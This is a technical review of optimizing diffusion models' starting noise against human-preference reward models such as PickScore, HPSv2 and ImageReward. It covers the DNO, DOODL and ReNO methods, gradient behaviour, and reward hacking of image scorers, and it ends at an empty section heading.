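# Optimizing the starting noise of diffusion models against human preference reward models

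## Starting noise, one-step generators and preference reward models

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from an array of random numbers and removing noise from it. The same prompt gives a different image for each starting array, and some are clearly better than others. Noise optimization keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the starting array in small steps to raise the image's score from a second network that predicts human preferences.

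Optimizing the starting noise is appealing because it doesn't require retraining the generator. But the reward model's score only approximates human judgement, so an optimizer can find images that score well and look bad, which is called reward hacking. The main open question about the method is how far researchers can prevent this and what they must give up to do so.

### From noise to image

Training a diffusion model starts with real images. The training procedure mixes an image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε (independent draws from a standard normal distribution) in growing proportion:

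x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

Here α_t falls and σ_t rises with the time t, until almost nothing of the image is left at t = T. The network learns to estimate the noise in such a mixture, which is equivalent to estimating ∇log p_t(x), the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. To generate a picture, a sampler starts with pure noise at time T and works back to time 0, typically in 20 to 50 steps, calling the network with the prompt at each step.

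There are two ways to run the process backwards, which Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, set side by side. One is to solve an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

dx = [f(t)x − ½g(t)² ∇log p_t(x)] dt

The other is to solve a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

dx = [f(t)x − g(t)² ∇log p_t(x)] dt + g(t) dw

The fixed functions f and g set how fast the image fades and the noise comes in, and dw is a fresh random increment. In theory both equations produce the same distribution of images. The ODE has no random term, so the starting noise z and the prompt determine the whole path and the final image. An SDE sampler draws new noise at every step, so the image also depends on those later draws. DDIM, a widely used sampler, covers both cases with a parameter η, which is zero for the ODE and positive for the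 SDE.

With a deterministic sampler, the frozen generator is a function G that takes the starting noise z and a prompt p and returns an image. Tang and colleagues also treat an SDE sampler as a function by counting all the noise arrays as inputs. With 50 steps, this gives the optimizer about fifty times as many numbers to adjust.

Most current generators run this process on a latent, a compressed array that a separate decoder network expands into pixels at the end. A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 pixel values, while the latent has 16,384 values for SDXL-Turbo and 65,536 for FLUX, according to *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026). The starting noise is the same size as the latent, so this is also how many values noise optimization can adjust.

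### Generators that need one step

Running the network fifty times per image is inconvenient in ordinary use and a much bigger problem in optimization, where every adjustment of z requires a new image. The amount of computation is usually measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which is how many times the generator network runs for one image. A one-step generator has an NFE of one. *NitroFusion2* (2026) writes the finished latent as G(z, 1, p), a single call in which the 1 marks the pure-noise end of the time scale.

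Developers make one-step generators by distillation, in which they train a student network to do in one call what a trained teacher model does in many. *Image-Free Timestep Distillation via Continuous-Time Consistency with Trajectory-Sampled Pairs* (2025) divides distillation methods by whether the student has to match the teacher's path from noise to image or only the overall distribution of the teacher's images.

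Adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD) belongs with the methods that match distributions. Its training loss, as *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) writes it, has two parts:

L_ADD = L_adv + λ L_distill

For the first part, a discriminator network learns to tell the student's images from real ones while the student learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, which pushes the student towards sharp, realistic pictures. The second part penalizes the distance between the student's prediction and the teacher's, with weight λ. Stability AI trained SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo this way, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL as their respective teachers. The *SDXL-Turbo Model Card* gives the model's working range as one to four steps.

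FLUX-schnell, a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, comes from a latent version of ADD (LADD) and also runs in one to four steps. According to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), ADD's discriminator compares images in pixel space, whereas LADD's compares features from a pretrained latent diffusion network, which avoids the computation needed for decoding.

SANA-Sprint, the fourth one-step generator that recurs in this literature, uses continuous-time consistency distillation. Consistency methods train the student model to predict the same finished image from neighbouring points on a path from noise to image. If the predictions agree along the whole path, the student can produce the final image from pure noise in one step.

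A student that matches only the teacher's distribution may turn a given z into a different image than the teacher would. SDXL-Turbo has its own map from noise to image, so a z tuned for SDXL-Turbo is not necessarily good for SDXL.

### Models of human preference

Most of the scores in use build on CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn an image and a text into vectors. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. *CLIPScore* (2021) uses this similarity to measure how well a caption fits an image. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) restates the formula as 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. CLIPScore doesn't take human preferences into account, so an ugly image can score highly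 if it matches the prompt.

The LAION Aesthetic Score has the opposite gap, because it ignores the prompt. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a predictor of people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The ratings cover 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. The predictor is a linear function of the CLIP image vector alone, so an attractive image scores no lower for showing the wrong thing. Schuhmann also tried deeper networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but kept the linear model because its rankings looked best.

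The other three reward models take both the prompt and the image as input. All three learn from comparisons between two images for the same prompt. Training raises the probability σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function. Because this formula uses only the difference between two scores, the absolute level of a score means little. Training also does not constrain the scores of images unlike any in the comparisons.

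In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where volunteers typed their own prompts, received two images and picked one or declared a tie. They created PickScore by fine-tuning a large CLIP model on a training set of 583,747 such comparisons from 4,375 users. They noticed that PickScore often scored the more attractive image higher, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that PickScore tracks looks far more than prompt fidelity.

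For *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2), Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, who made 798,090 choices between images from nine generators and a collection of real photographs. The team also had ChatGPT remove style words such as "artstation" from the prompts, on the grounds that these confuse annotators and favour generators that can interpret them. The underlying network is again a large CLIP model.

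*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller and more closely supervised dataset of 136,892 compared pairs on 8,878 prompts. Trained annotators rated each image for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images. The ImageReward model uses BLIP, a different image-and-text network, and combines text and image features before scoring, whereas CLIP-based scores only compare a finished text vector with a finished image vector. This may partly explain why ImageReward is more sensitive to what the prompt asks for.

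The scales have little in common, which matters when reading reported gains.

| Score | What the number is | Values without optimization |
|---|---|---|
| LAION Aesthetic Score | Predicted rating, nominally 1 to 10 | 5.65 for SD-Turbo, 5.99 for FLUX-schnell |
| PickScore | Product of text and image vectors | 0.219 for FLUX-schnell |
| HPSv2 | Product of text and image vectors, times 100 | About 23 to 28 across 20 generators |
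| ImageReward | Unbounded, centred near 0 | −1.24 for CogView 2, 0.25 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| CLIPScore | Cosine, with or without the factor 2.5 | About 0.20 to 0.28 across six generators (plain cosine) |

An aesthetic score of 6 is already high. Of the 2.37 billion English-captioned images that Schuhmann sorted, only 12 million, about one in 200, reached it, and 625,000 reached 6.5. A gain of a full point on HPSv2 is large, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 are just 0.19 apart on photographic prompts. ImageReward scores are much more spread out. THUDM's *ImageReward* code repository compares them to a standard normal distribution, and *Ctrl-Z Sampling* (2025) gives their typical range as −2 to +2.

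On held-out Pick-a-Pic examples, PickScore matched the user's preference 70.5% of the time. Human experts, whom Kirstain and colleagues recruited from among their own friends and colleagues, matched it 68.0% of the time without knowing what the user had in mind. Random guessing scores 56.8% because of how the test credits ties, and the aesthetic predictor did no better.

Wu and colleagues report higher figures on their own test set, 83.3% for HPSv2 and 79.8% for PickScore. But that set compares images from generators of very different quality, which makes the better image easier to identify. Noise optimization compares images from one generator, where the differences are finer. Their closest test to this uses the ImageReward test set, which contains only Stable Diffusion images. There HPSv2 scored 65.7%, ImageReward 65.1% and PickScore 62.9%, while two people agreed with each other 65.3%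 of the time. A reward model used for noise optimization is therefore right about two-thirds of the time on images that have not been optimized to raise its score.

Researchers usually guard against those mistakes by optimizing against one reward model and checking the result with others, called held-out reward models. This check is weaker than it looks because PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor all use CLIP encoders and may have the same flaws.

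*NoiseAR* (2025), a study of better starting noises, describes a newer preference model called MPS, which was trained on 918,315 choices. MPS scores aesthetics, match with the prompt and detail separately, and also gives an overall score. *HPSv3* (2025) replaced CLIP with a much larger vision-language model and trained it on roughly a million comparisons. *HPSv3++* (2026) added 212,000 comparisons between images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator, because reward models trained on older generators misjudge the output of newer ones. The same paper found that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during fine-tuning, which left less signal for ranking the images.

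Researchers have so far used these models more as rewards for fine-tuning than for noise optimization. In their ICML 2026 paper, Hwang and Sung still optimized the Aesthetic Score, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Other work still uses the same four for evaluation, including *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026). This makes results comparable across years, but much of the evidence on noise optimization therefore rests on preferences collected by 2023 about images that current generators easily surpass.

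### The optimization problem

With G for the frozen generator and r for the reward model, the problem is:

maximize r(G(z, p), p) over z, starting from a random Gaussian z

The generator and reward model stay fixed, and only the starting noise z is optimized. The usual reward models are differentiable, so the chain rule gives the direction in which to change each entry of z. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the score to the pixels, then through the decoder and the generator to z. DOODL and DNO backpropagate through a many-step sampler, and ReNO through a one-step generator.

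Reward fine-tuning uses the same two networks but changes the weights θ to raise the average of r(G_θ(z, p), p) over random noises and a set of training prompts. The training happens once, and generating an image afterwards takes the same compute as before. However, a new reward requires new training, and the gains may not carry over to prompts unlike those in the training set. Noise optimization must be run for every image, but it doesn't rely on generalizing from training prompts. The two methods can be combined by optimizing the noise of a fine-tuned model.

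Guided sampling also leaves the weights unchanged, but it adds a push towards higher reward at each sampler step, before the image is finished. Noise optimization always scores a finished image, whereas guided sampling has to rely on an estimate of the final image, which Tang and colleagues consider too noisy for complicated rewards.

The simplest alternative to optimizing the noise is best-of-N sampling, which makes images from N starting noises and keeps the one with the highest score. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to choose among images made from different noises and slightly different prompt wordings, human raters preferred its choice to the plain output 71.4% of the time. In *ReNO*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) took the success of such selection as a reason to search for a better noise directly. Best-of-N draws each noise without using earlier results, whereas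 gradient-based optimization uses the gradient of each image's score to adjust the next noise.

Best-of-N only tries noise drawn from a Gaussian, the kind of input the generator was trained on. Gradient-based optimization lacks this safeguard because nothing in the objective above keeps z like a Gaussian sample.

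## Optimizing noise through a many-step sampler

Optimizing the starting noise of a standard diffusion model requires carrying the reward's gradient back through every step of the sampler, and a direct implementation runs out of memory. The gradient can also shrink or grow so much that it becomes hard to use. DOODL, D-Flow and DNO, three methods from 2023 and 2024, handle these problems differently.

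### One update of the noise

Let x_T be the starting noise z and x_0 the finished latent. A deterministic DDIM step computes

x_{t−1} = a_t x_t + b_t ε(x_t, t, p)

Here ε is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, and the noise schedule fixes the numbers a_t and b_t. An update of z begins by generating and scoring an image. Backpropagation then starts with ∇r(x_0), the direction in which the latent would have to change to score higher, and converts this into a direction for x_1, then for x_2, and so on up to z:

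∇_z r = J_Tᵀ ⋯ J_2ᵀ J_1ᵀ ∇r(x_0), with J_t = a_t I + b_t ∂ε/∂x_t

J_t is the Jacobian of one step, a matrix of how strongly each number in x_{t−1} changes with each number in x_t. The software never builds these huge matrices, because one backward pass through the network gives the product of J_tᵀ and a vector. Finally, the optimizer moves z a small distance, in the simplest case to z + ℓ∇_z r with step size ℓ, and the cycle repeats from the new z.

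Fifty updates with a 50-step sampler take 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes through the network for one image. Classifier-free guidance, the usual way to strengthen the prompt's influence, doubles both numbers because it runs the network with and without the prompt at every step.

### Fitting the computation into memory

A backward pass needs the intermediate results of each layer, called activations, so standard software stores all of them during the forward pass. For 50 steps of a leading diffusion model, this takes close to a terabyte of memory, according to *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023). *DITTO* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2024), which optimized the starting noise of music generators, warned that even two or three steps can cause memory errors.

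The method of Wallace and colleagues, DOODL, gets around this with a reversible sampler named EDICT. EDICT carries two latents, x and y, which start from the same noise. With the time indices left out, each step computes

x′ = a x + b ε(y)
y′ = a y + b ε(x′)
x_new = m x′ + (1 − m) y′
y_new = m y′ + (1 − m) x_new

where m is 0.93. One can solve these lines backwards for the old x and y, because at every stage the network's input is already known. Ordinary DDIM lacks this property: recovering x_t from x_{t−1} would require ε(x_t), and x_t is the unknown. With EDICT, the backward pass can rebuild each latent as it needs it, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

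But EDICT has to run the network for both latents. Novack and colleagues argue that this doubles time and memory compared with their own approach, and that the two latents can drift apart, which makes the optimization unstable and prone to reward hacking. They instead use gradient checkpointing, which discards the activations, stores only the latents x_T to x_0, and reruns the network at each step of the backward pass. Fifty latents with 16,384 values each take about 3 megabytes in 32-bit precision, so nearly all the memory goes to the activations of a single step. Checkpointing adds one forward run per step.

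Wallace and colleagues considered checkpointing and expected it to multiply the work of a backward pass by the number of steps. It does if memory must stay strictly constant, but storing the latents, which are small, avoids this increase. D-Flow and DNO both adopted checkpointing.

*D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) also shortens the sampler, and most of its experiments use an ODE solver with only six network evaluations. Even so, optimization usually took 5 to 15 minutes for one 128-pixel image, and as long as 30 to 40 minutes with large text-to-image models. The paper tests the method on tasks such as filling in missing parts of images and audio and generating molecules with given properties, but does not optimize preference rewards.

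### Gradients that shrink or grow

The formula for ∇_z r multiplies the reward gradient by one matrix per step. If these matrices mostly shrink vectors, little of the gradient reaches z, and if they mostly stretch them, it can explode. Reports differ on which happens. *EasyTune* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for motion generation, found that the product decays rapidly towards zero at the noisy end. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, needed a learning rate of 0.1 for DOODL where one-step guidance used 30, and attributed this partly to gradients growing through repeated use of the network and partly to momentum. The placement of the steps may matter more than their number. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026), extra steps made gradients less stable mainly when the last transition began very close to the clean data.

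D-Flow's theory offers a possible explanation for the disagreement. Ben-Hamu and colleagues considered a perfectly trained model and showed that each step's Jacobian then has the form

J_t = (1 − h u_t) I + h v_t C_t

where h is the step length, u_t and v_t are positive numbers, and C_t is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x_t. In directions where those images hardly differ, C_t contributes almost nothing and the gradient shrinks at every step. Where they differ a lot, the second term offsets the shrinkage or outweighs it. So the same gradient may vanish in some directions and grow in others.

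This selective shrinkage is useful. Let J be the Jacobian of the whole generator G. A small step ℓJᵀ∇r in the noise changes the image by approximately ℓJJᵀ∇r, which is the reward gradient after the generator has damped the directions in which real images don't vary. Optimizing the pixels directly would follow ∇r itself, which can raise the score through imperceptible changes. In one D-Flow example, the optimizer had to match 90% of the pixels of a target photograph, starting from a picture of a bulbul, a songbird. The intermediate images looked like other species of bulbul rather than corrupted photographs.

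But this protection is limited, because the formula assumes an infinitesimal step and a network without errors. After many steps, z may be unlike any noise from training, and the theory doesn't cover how a real network behaves there.

The three methods set their step sizes differently. DOODL clips every entry of the update at 0.001, adds momentum and a little fresh noise, and rescales z to its original length after each update. D-Flow uses L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature from past gradients, with a line search to choose how far to move. DNO uses Adam, which divides each entry's step by a running estimate of that entry's gradient size, so the overall scale of the gradient has little effect on the step size. None of these techniques can recover directions in which the gradient has vanished completely.

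Later methods avoid computing the full product. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, wrote the finished image as the starting noise plus the sum of the network's contributions at all steps. They then treated every contribution except the one at the starting noise as a constant, which leaves only J_Tᵀ∇r(x_0) and cut the computation by about 90%. In text-guided face editing, this shortcut reached a CLIP score of 32.18, against 28.76 for DOODL, and changed the original faces less. In matching a reference style, it achieved a lower style loss (268 against 357) but followed the prompt slightly less well. Dou and colleagues suspect that the shortcut helps by avoiding exploding gradients. *StressDream* (2026), which optimizes the noise of video models, replaces the whole product with a constant.

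*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took the network out of the gradient in another way. Its method, DTO, treats the starting noise and the network's 50 noise estimates as free variables and adjusts them directly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DTO took 16.7 seconds per image and DNO took 427 seconds. That makes DTO about 26 times faster, although the paper's text gives the difference as tenfold.

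But the result is then not an image that the generator would have produced. To limit this departure, Zhang and colleagues move the altered estimates from the noisier half of the process partway back towards the network's own. Without this correction, the optimized reward, HPSv2, was higher (44.49 rather than 40.75), but the held-out ImageReward score was −0.04 rather than 0.70, slightly below its value without any optimization.

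### What DNO guarantees

Direct noise optimization (DNO), which Tang and colleagues presented at ICML in July 2025, uses the full gradient. The main experiments run Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 DDIM steps and optimize the noise using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. Checkpointing keeps GPU memory use to 15 to 20 gigabytes.

Tang and colleagues also proved that small gradient steps raise the expected reward. Write f(z) = r(G(z, p), p) for the reward as a function of the noise. The theorem assumes that f is L-smooth, which means that for any two noises

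‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖

The constant L limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. If it is small, the slope at z remains a good guide to the reward some distance away. A standard result for smooth functions then bounds the reward at any other noise from below:

f(z′) ≥ f(z) + ∇f(z)·(z′ − z) − (L/2)‖z′ − z‖²

Gradient ascent chooses z′ = z + ℓ∇f(z). Substituting this gives f(z′) ≥ f(z) + (ℓ − ℓ²L/2)‖∇f(z)‖², and averaging over random starting noises gives the theorem:

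E[reward after the step] ≥ E[reward before] + (ℓ − ℓ²L/2) · E‖∇f(z)‖²

The factor in brackets is positive when ℓ is below 2/L and largest at ℓ = 1/L. With L = 10, a step size of 0.1 guarantees a gain of 0.05 times the mean squared gradient. At 0.2 the guaranteed gain is zero, and beyond that the bound no longer rules out a fall in reward. The derivation holds for each starting noise separately, so under these assumptions no individual image loses reward.

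The theorem is hard to use for choosing a step size, because Tang and colleagues don't estimate L. They support the smoothness assumption by citing earlier observations that images change smoothly with the noise. The theorem covers plain gradient ascent, but the experiments use Adam, whose rescaled steps can point in a different direction from the gradient.

The guaranteed gain disappears when the gradient in z is zero, which can happen in three situations. The image may be at a local peak of the reward. The generator's output may have stopped changing with the noise, which often means the sample is at the edge of what the model can produce. Or the reward may increase only in directions the generator cannot move the image. Tang and colleagues illustrate the last case with a toy model that generates points on a horizontal line and a reward equal to a point's height. Moving a point up would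 raise its reward, but changing the noise can only move it along the line.

The inequality involves only rewards and reward gradients, so the theorem would hold equally for a reward that measured an image's brightness. It does not guarantee that a higher-scoring image looks better. Zhang and colleagues compared DNO with best-of-10 sampling on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DNO raised the average HPSv2 score from 23.48 to 33.70, while best-of-10 reached 27.48. Two annotators then rated 50 images from each method on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 3.33 for DNO, 3.31 for best-of-10 and 3.00 for unoptimized images. The sample is small, but DNO's large lead in reward over best-of-10 almost disappeared in the human ratings.

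### Optimizing the noise added at every step

DOODL and D-Flow optimize only the starting noise z. DNO uses the SDE version of DDIM and optimizes the noise added at each of its 50 steps along with z. Tang and colleagues argue that this can do no worse than optimizing z alone with the ODE version.

Their argument compares how the two samplers build x_{t−1}. Both combine an estimate of the clean image with noise of total strength σ_{t−1}, and they differ only in the noise part:

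ODE: σ_{t−1} ε
SDE: √(σ_{t−1}² − s_t²) ε + s_t z_t

Here s_t is the strength of the fresh noise z_t. The two expressions are equal if

z_t = c_t ε, with c_t = (σ_{t−1} − √(σ_{t−1}² − s_t²)) / s_t

An optimizer that can choose the step noises could therefore pick these values and reproduce the ODE path exactly, so the highest reward over z and all the step noises must be at least as high as the highest reward over z alone. In their experiments, the reward also rose faster per gradient step with the SDE sampler, both in a two-dimensional toy problem and when optimizing the Aesthetic Score on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

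The inequality is correct, but it doesn't explain the faster progress because it compares the best possible rewards, not the rewards that a few minutes of gradient ascent will find. Tang and colleagues attribute that progress to finer control over the generation. Another plausible reason is that the gradient for the noise at a late step passes through only a few Jacobians, so it is less likely to vanish.

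A more serious difficulty arises when the step noises have to look like Gaussian draws, which DNO's regularizer encourages. The factor c_t never exceeds 1, and reaches it only if all the noise after the step is fresh. If s_t is 0.6 times σ_{t−1}, for example, c_t is (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or one third. A Gaussian draw of 16,384 numbers almost always has a length within 2 or 3 of 128. An accurate noise estimate ε is on average no longer than that, so the z_t that reproduces the ODE path would have a length of about 43, which a random draw would essentially never produce. Guidance can lengthen ε, but would have to triple its length to close the gap. Independent draws are also nearly uncorrelated, while the required step noises probably resemble each other because the network's estimates change gradually from step to step.

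Constraining the step noises to be typical therefore rules out the ODE path, so the argument that the SDE version can do no worse no longer applies. The constrained SDE version may still be better, but that has to be tested experimentally. The example also shows that unusual step noises don't necessarily spoil an image, since these reproduce an ordinary ODE sample exactly.

DTO gives some indirect evidence on how much the later noises matter. When Zhang and colleagues restricted it to the starting noise, the HPSv2 score was 37.49, compared with 40.75 for the full method. Adjusting only the second half of the steps gave 24.25, barely above the unoptimized model's 23.48. On SDXL, the ODE and SDE versions of DTO scored almost the same, 43.01 and 43.03. That comparison doesn't show how much the later noises matter for DNO, because the ODE version of DTO already has free variables at every step.

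### Rewards without gradients

Some rewards have no usable gradient. The size of a JPEG file comes from a compression program that isn't differentiable, and a company may offer a reward model through an interface that returns only scores. Tang and colleagues compared three ways to optimize the noise for such rewards.

The simplest method, ZO-SGD, treats the generator and the reward as one black box. It adds small random perturbations μξ to z, generates an image from each, and moves z toward the perturbations that raised the score. Because the generator is still differentiable, the two hybrid methods estimate only the reward's gradient at the image x = G(z), then backpropagate that estimate exactly through the generator.

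Hybrid-1 perturbs the image:

H₁ = E[(r(x + μξ) − r(x)) ξ]

This average is approximately proportional to ∇r(x). But x + μξ is a noisy image, and a reward model trained on clean images may score it unreliably.

Hybrid-2 perturbs the noise instead and compares the resulting images:

H₂ = E[(r(G(z + μξ)) − r(x)) (G(z + μξ) − x)]

The reward model now scores only images that the generator made. For small μ, the image changes by about μJξ and the reward by about μ∇r·Jξ, so the product of the two changes averages to about μ²JJᵀ∇r(x). H₂ is therefore approximately proportional to JJᵀ∇r(x), although Tang and colleagues describe it, too, as approximately proportional to ∇r(x). The matrix JJᵀ, which also appears in D-Flow's analysis, gives more weight to image changes that the generator can easily make. After backpropagation, the Hybrid-2 estimate is still an uphill direction, because its inner product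 with the true noise gradient is proportional to ‖JJᵀ∇r‖², which cannot be negative.

Tang and colleagues tested the methods on JPEG file size and the Aesthetic Score, withholding the Aesthetic Score's gradient. To equalize the time per update, they gave ZO-SGD 16 random samples, Hybrid-1 eight and Hybrid-2 four. Hybrid-2 improved fastest and reached the highest final score on both rewards, while ZO-SGD was the slowest. Hybrid-1 did poorly on the Aesthetic Score, as one would expect if grainy images mislead the reward model. Optimizing the Aesthetic Score with its true gradient still took far fewer updates than with any of the estimates. All these runs omitted DNO's regularizer and measured only the reward, so they compare search speed rather than image quality.

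Hybrid-2 still has to backpropagate through the sampler, which takes memory and time. Other methods use only the scores of finished images. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) searches for better noise without gradients, and *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* also treats both the generator and the reward model as black boxes.

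## Optimizing noise through a one-step generator

With a one-step generator, the gradient of the reward with respect to the starting noise does not involve a long product of Jacobians. ReNO (reward-based noise optimization), which Eyring and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this to improve an image in 20 to 50 seconds. The reward becomes the main difficulty because the noise is so easy to optimize.

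### One Jacobian instead of fifty

With one step, the gradient for the starting noise is

∇_z r = Jᵀ ∇r(x_0), with J = ∂x_0/∂z

If every step of a 50-step sampler shrinks the gradient by 10% in some direction, only 0.5% of it reaches z, compared with 90% for a single such step. The one-step network still has many layers, but it is designed to let gradients pass through them, since training depends on this. The backward pass also needs the activations of only one call, so reversible samplers and checkpointing are unnecessary.

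The gradients can still vary widely in size. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) measured them during noise optimization with one-step generators. At the first update, the ImageReward gradient had an average length of 11.5 and a standard deviation of 72.7, so a few gradients were far larger than the rest.

A gradient of reasonable size may also point in an unhelpful direction. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ORIGEN, a gradient method that adds random noise to each update. ORIGEN was meant to raise the Aesthetic Score, but on LCM, a one-step consistency model, it lowered the score from 4.59 to 4.45. It raised the score on SDXL-Turbo, so the problem depends on the generator.

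### The ReNO algorithm

ReNO maximizes a weighted sum of reward models plus a small term K(z), which discourages noise vectors of unusual length:

λ₁r₁(G(z, p), p) + … + λ₄r₄(G(z, p), p) + 0.01 K(z)

It starts from a random z and a velocity v of zero, then repeats four operations 50 times:

1. Generate the image G(z, p) and score it with all four reward models.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient g of the objective. If g is longer than 0.1, shrink it to that length.
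3. Set v to 0.9v + ηg and add v to z.
4. If the weighted reward is the highest so far, save the image.

The output is the saved image, which may not be the last one generated. The step size η is 5 for 512-pixel images and 10 for HyperSDXL, a one-step version of SDXL that makes 1024-pixel images. The velocity adds momentum by carrying most of each update into the next. The formula above follows the paper's pseudocode, which is simpler than the Nesterov momentum used in the experiments.

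Clipping prevents a single extreme gradient from moving z far, but it doesn't by itself keep z near its starting point. With η = 5, a clipped gradient adds 0.5 to the velocity, which can build up to almost 5 per update. If all 50 gradients pointed the same way, z would travel about 205, farther than its own length of about 128. If their directions were unrelated, it would travel about 30. Eyring and colleagues observed that the final image usually shares many details with the first one, which suggests that z moves only a moderate distance in practice.

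The weights are 1 for ImageReward, 5 for HPSv2, 0.05 for PickScore and 1 for CLIPScore. These weights are hard to compare because the scores have different ranges. PickScore, for example, mostly runs from 20 to 30 on the scale used here. If every score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the weights become 4, 1, 0.5 and 1, so ImageReward has about 62% of the total weight.

### What each reward model contributes

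Eyring and colleagues ran ReNO on SD-Turbo with every combination of the four reward models. They used prompts from the benchmark T2I-CompBench to measure attribute binding, which is whether each object has the colour, shape or texture the prompt gives it. They also recorded the LAION Aesthetic Score, which none of the runs optimized.

| Reward optimized | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic Score |
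|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward | 0.778 | 0.630 | 0.746 | 5.713 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

Optimizing ImageReward alone achieves nearly all of the improvement in attribute binding but slightly lowers the Aesthetic Score. HPSv2 and PickScore raise the Aesthetic Score but help less with binding. Combining all four rewards improves both, although the aesthetic gain is only 0.06 on a nominal ten-point scale. CLIPScore adds almost nothing to the other three.

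ImageReward's lead may be partly an artefact of the benchmark. T2I-CompBench checks attributes through visual question answering with a version of BLIP, the network ImageReward is built on. If both make the same error on an image, optimizing the noise for ImageReward would raise the benchmark score without improving the image.

The Aesthetic Score was a poor reward. When Eyring and colleagues optimized it, the score rose but the images did not always look better. They suspect it is easier to exploit because it ignores the prompt.

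### Why mixing rewards and stopping early should help

Suppose each reward model's score is r_i = q + e_i, where q is the image's real quality and e_i is the model's error. Averaging the scores leaves the gradient of q unchanged. If four models make unrelated errors of similar size, the average error gradient is about half as large as a single model's. Exploiting a flaw in any one model then raises the average score less than it raises that model's own score.

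ReNO's uneven weights weaken this benefit. If the errors are equally large after rescaling, ReNO's mixture reduces them only about as much as 2.3 equally weighted models would.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the reward models share. If every model overrates saturated colours, for example, the average will too. Some shared errors are likely, because three of ReNO's four models are based on CLIP.

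Eyring and colleagues also left out each reward in turn and checked whether its score still rose. On SD-Turbo, the omitted score rose for 80% of images when it was CLIPScore, 90% for ImageReward, 91% for PickScore and 95% for HPSv2. They take this as evidence that most images really improved, but errors shared by the reward models would produce the same pattern.

Another result suggests that the rewards don't fully measure how well an image matches its prompt. After optimization, the one-step generator PixArt-α DMD had the highest reward scores of the three models in this test, but the lowest average on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the requested objects, counts, colours and positions.

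Early stopping relies on the optimizer making useful changes before harmful ones. Eyring and colleagues illustrated this with a deliberately crude reward for making the image red or blue. A solid block of colour would have scored highest, but the optimization first recoloured the car in the picture, then began to change the background. Ten updates gave a satisfactory result. In Kasaei and colleagues' experiments, benchmark scores stopped improving after about 50 updates and fell slightly in some categories.

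But a fixed limit doesn't account for when a particular image starts to deteriorate. ReNO also returns the image with the highest reward, so if reward hacking begins at update 30, that will probably be one of the later, worse images.

Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, tested ReNO without either defence. They optimized a single reward, either ImageReward for 400 updates or PickScore for 800, and used the other model as a held-out check. One of their two generators was DMD2, a one-step version of SDXL trained to match SDXL's distribution of images. Each cell below gives the optimized score, then the held-out score.

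| Generator and optimized reward | No optimization | ReNO | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2, ImageReward | 0.57 / 21.43 | 1.38 / 20.99 | 1.65 / 22.17 |
| DMD2, PickScore | 20.45 / 0.34 | 23.40 / 0.54 | 22.05 / 0.89 |
| SDXL-Turbo, ImageReward | 1.05 / 22.88 | 1.74 / 22.96 | 1.69 / 23.28 |
| SDXL-Turbo, PickScore | 21.54 / 0.53 | 25.10 / 0.78 | 23.19 / 0.89 |

ReNO reached the higher optimized score in three of the four cases, but best-of-N had the higher held-out score in all four. With ImageReward on DMD2, ReNO lowered the held-out score below that of the original images. Chang and Ye conclude that gradient-based methods are prone to reward hacking. Their test shows that this can happen without ReNO's usual defences, a mixture of reward models and a limit of 50 updates, but it doesn't measure how well those defences prevent it.

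### Benchmarks and human ratings

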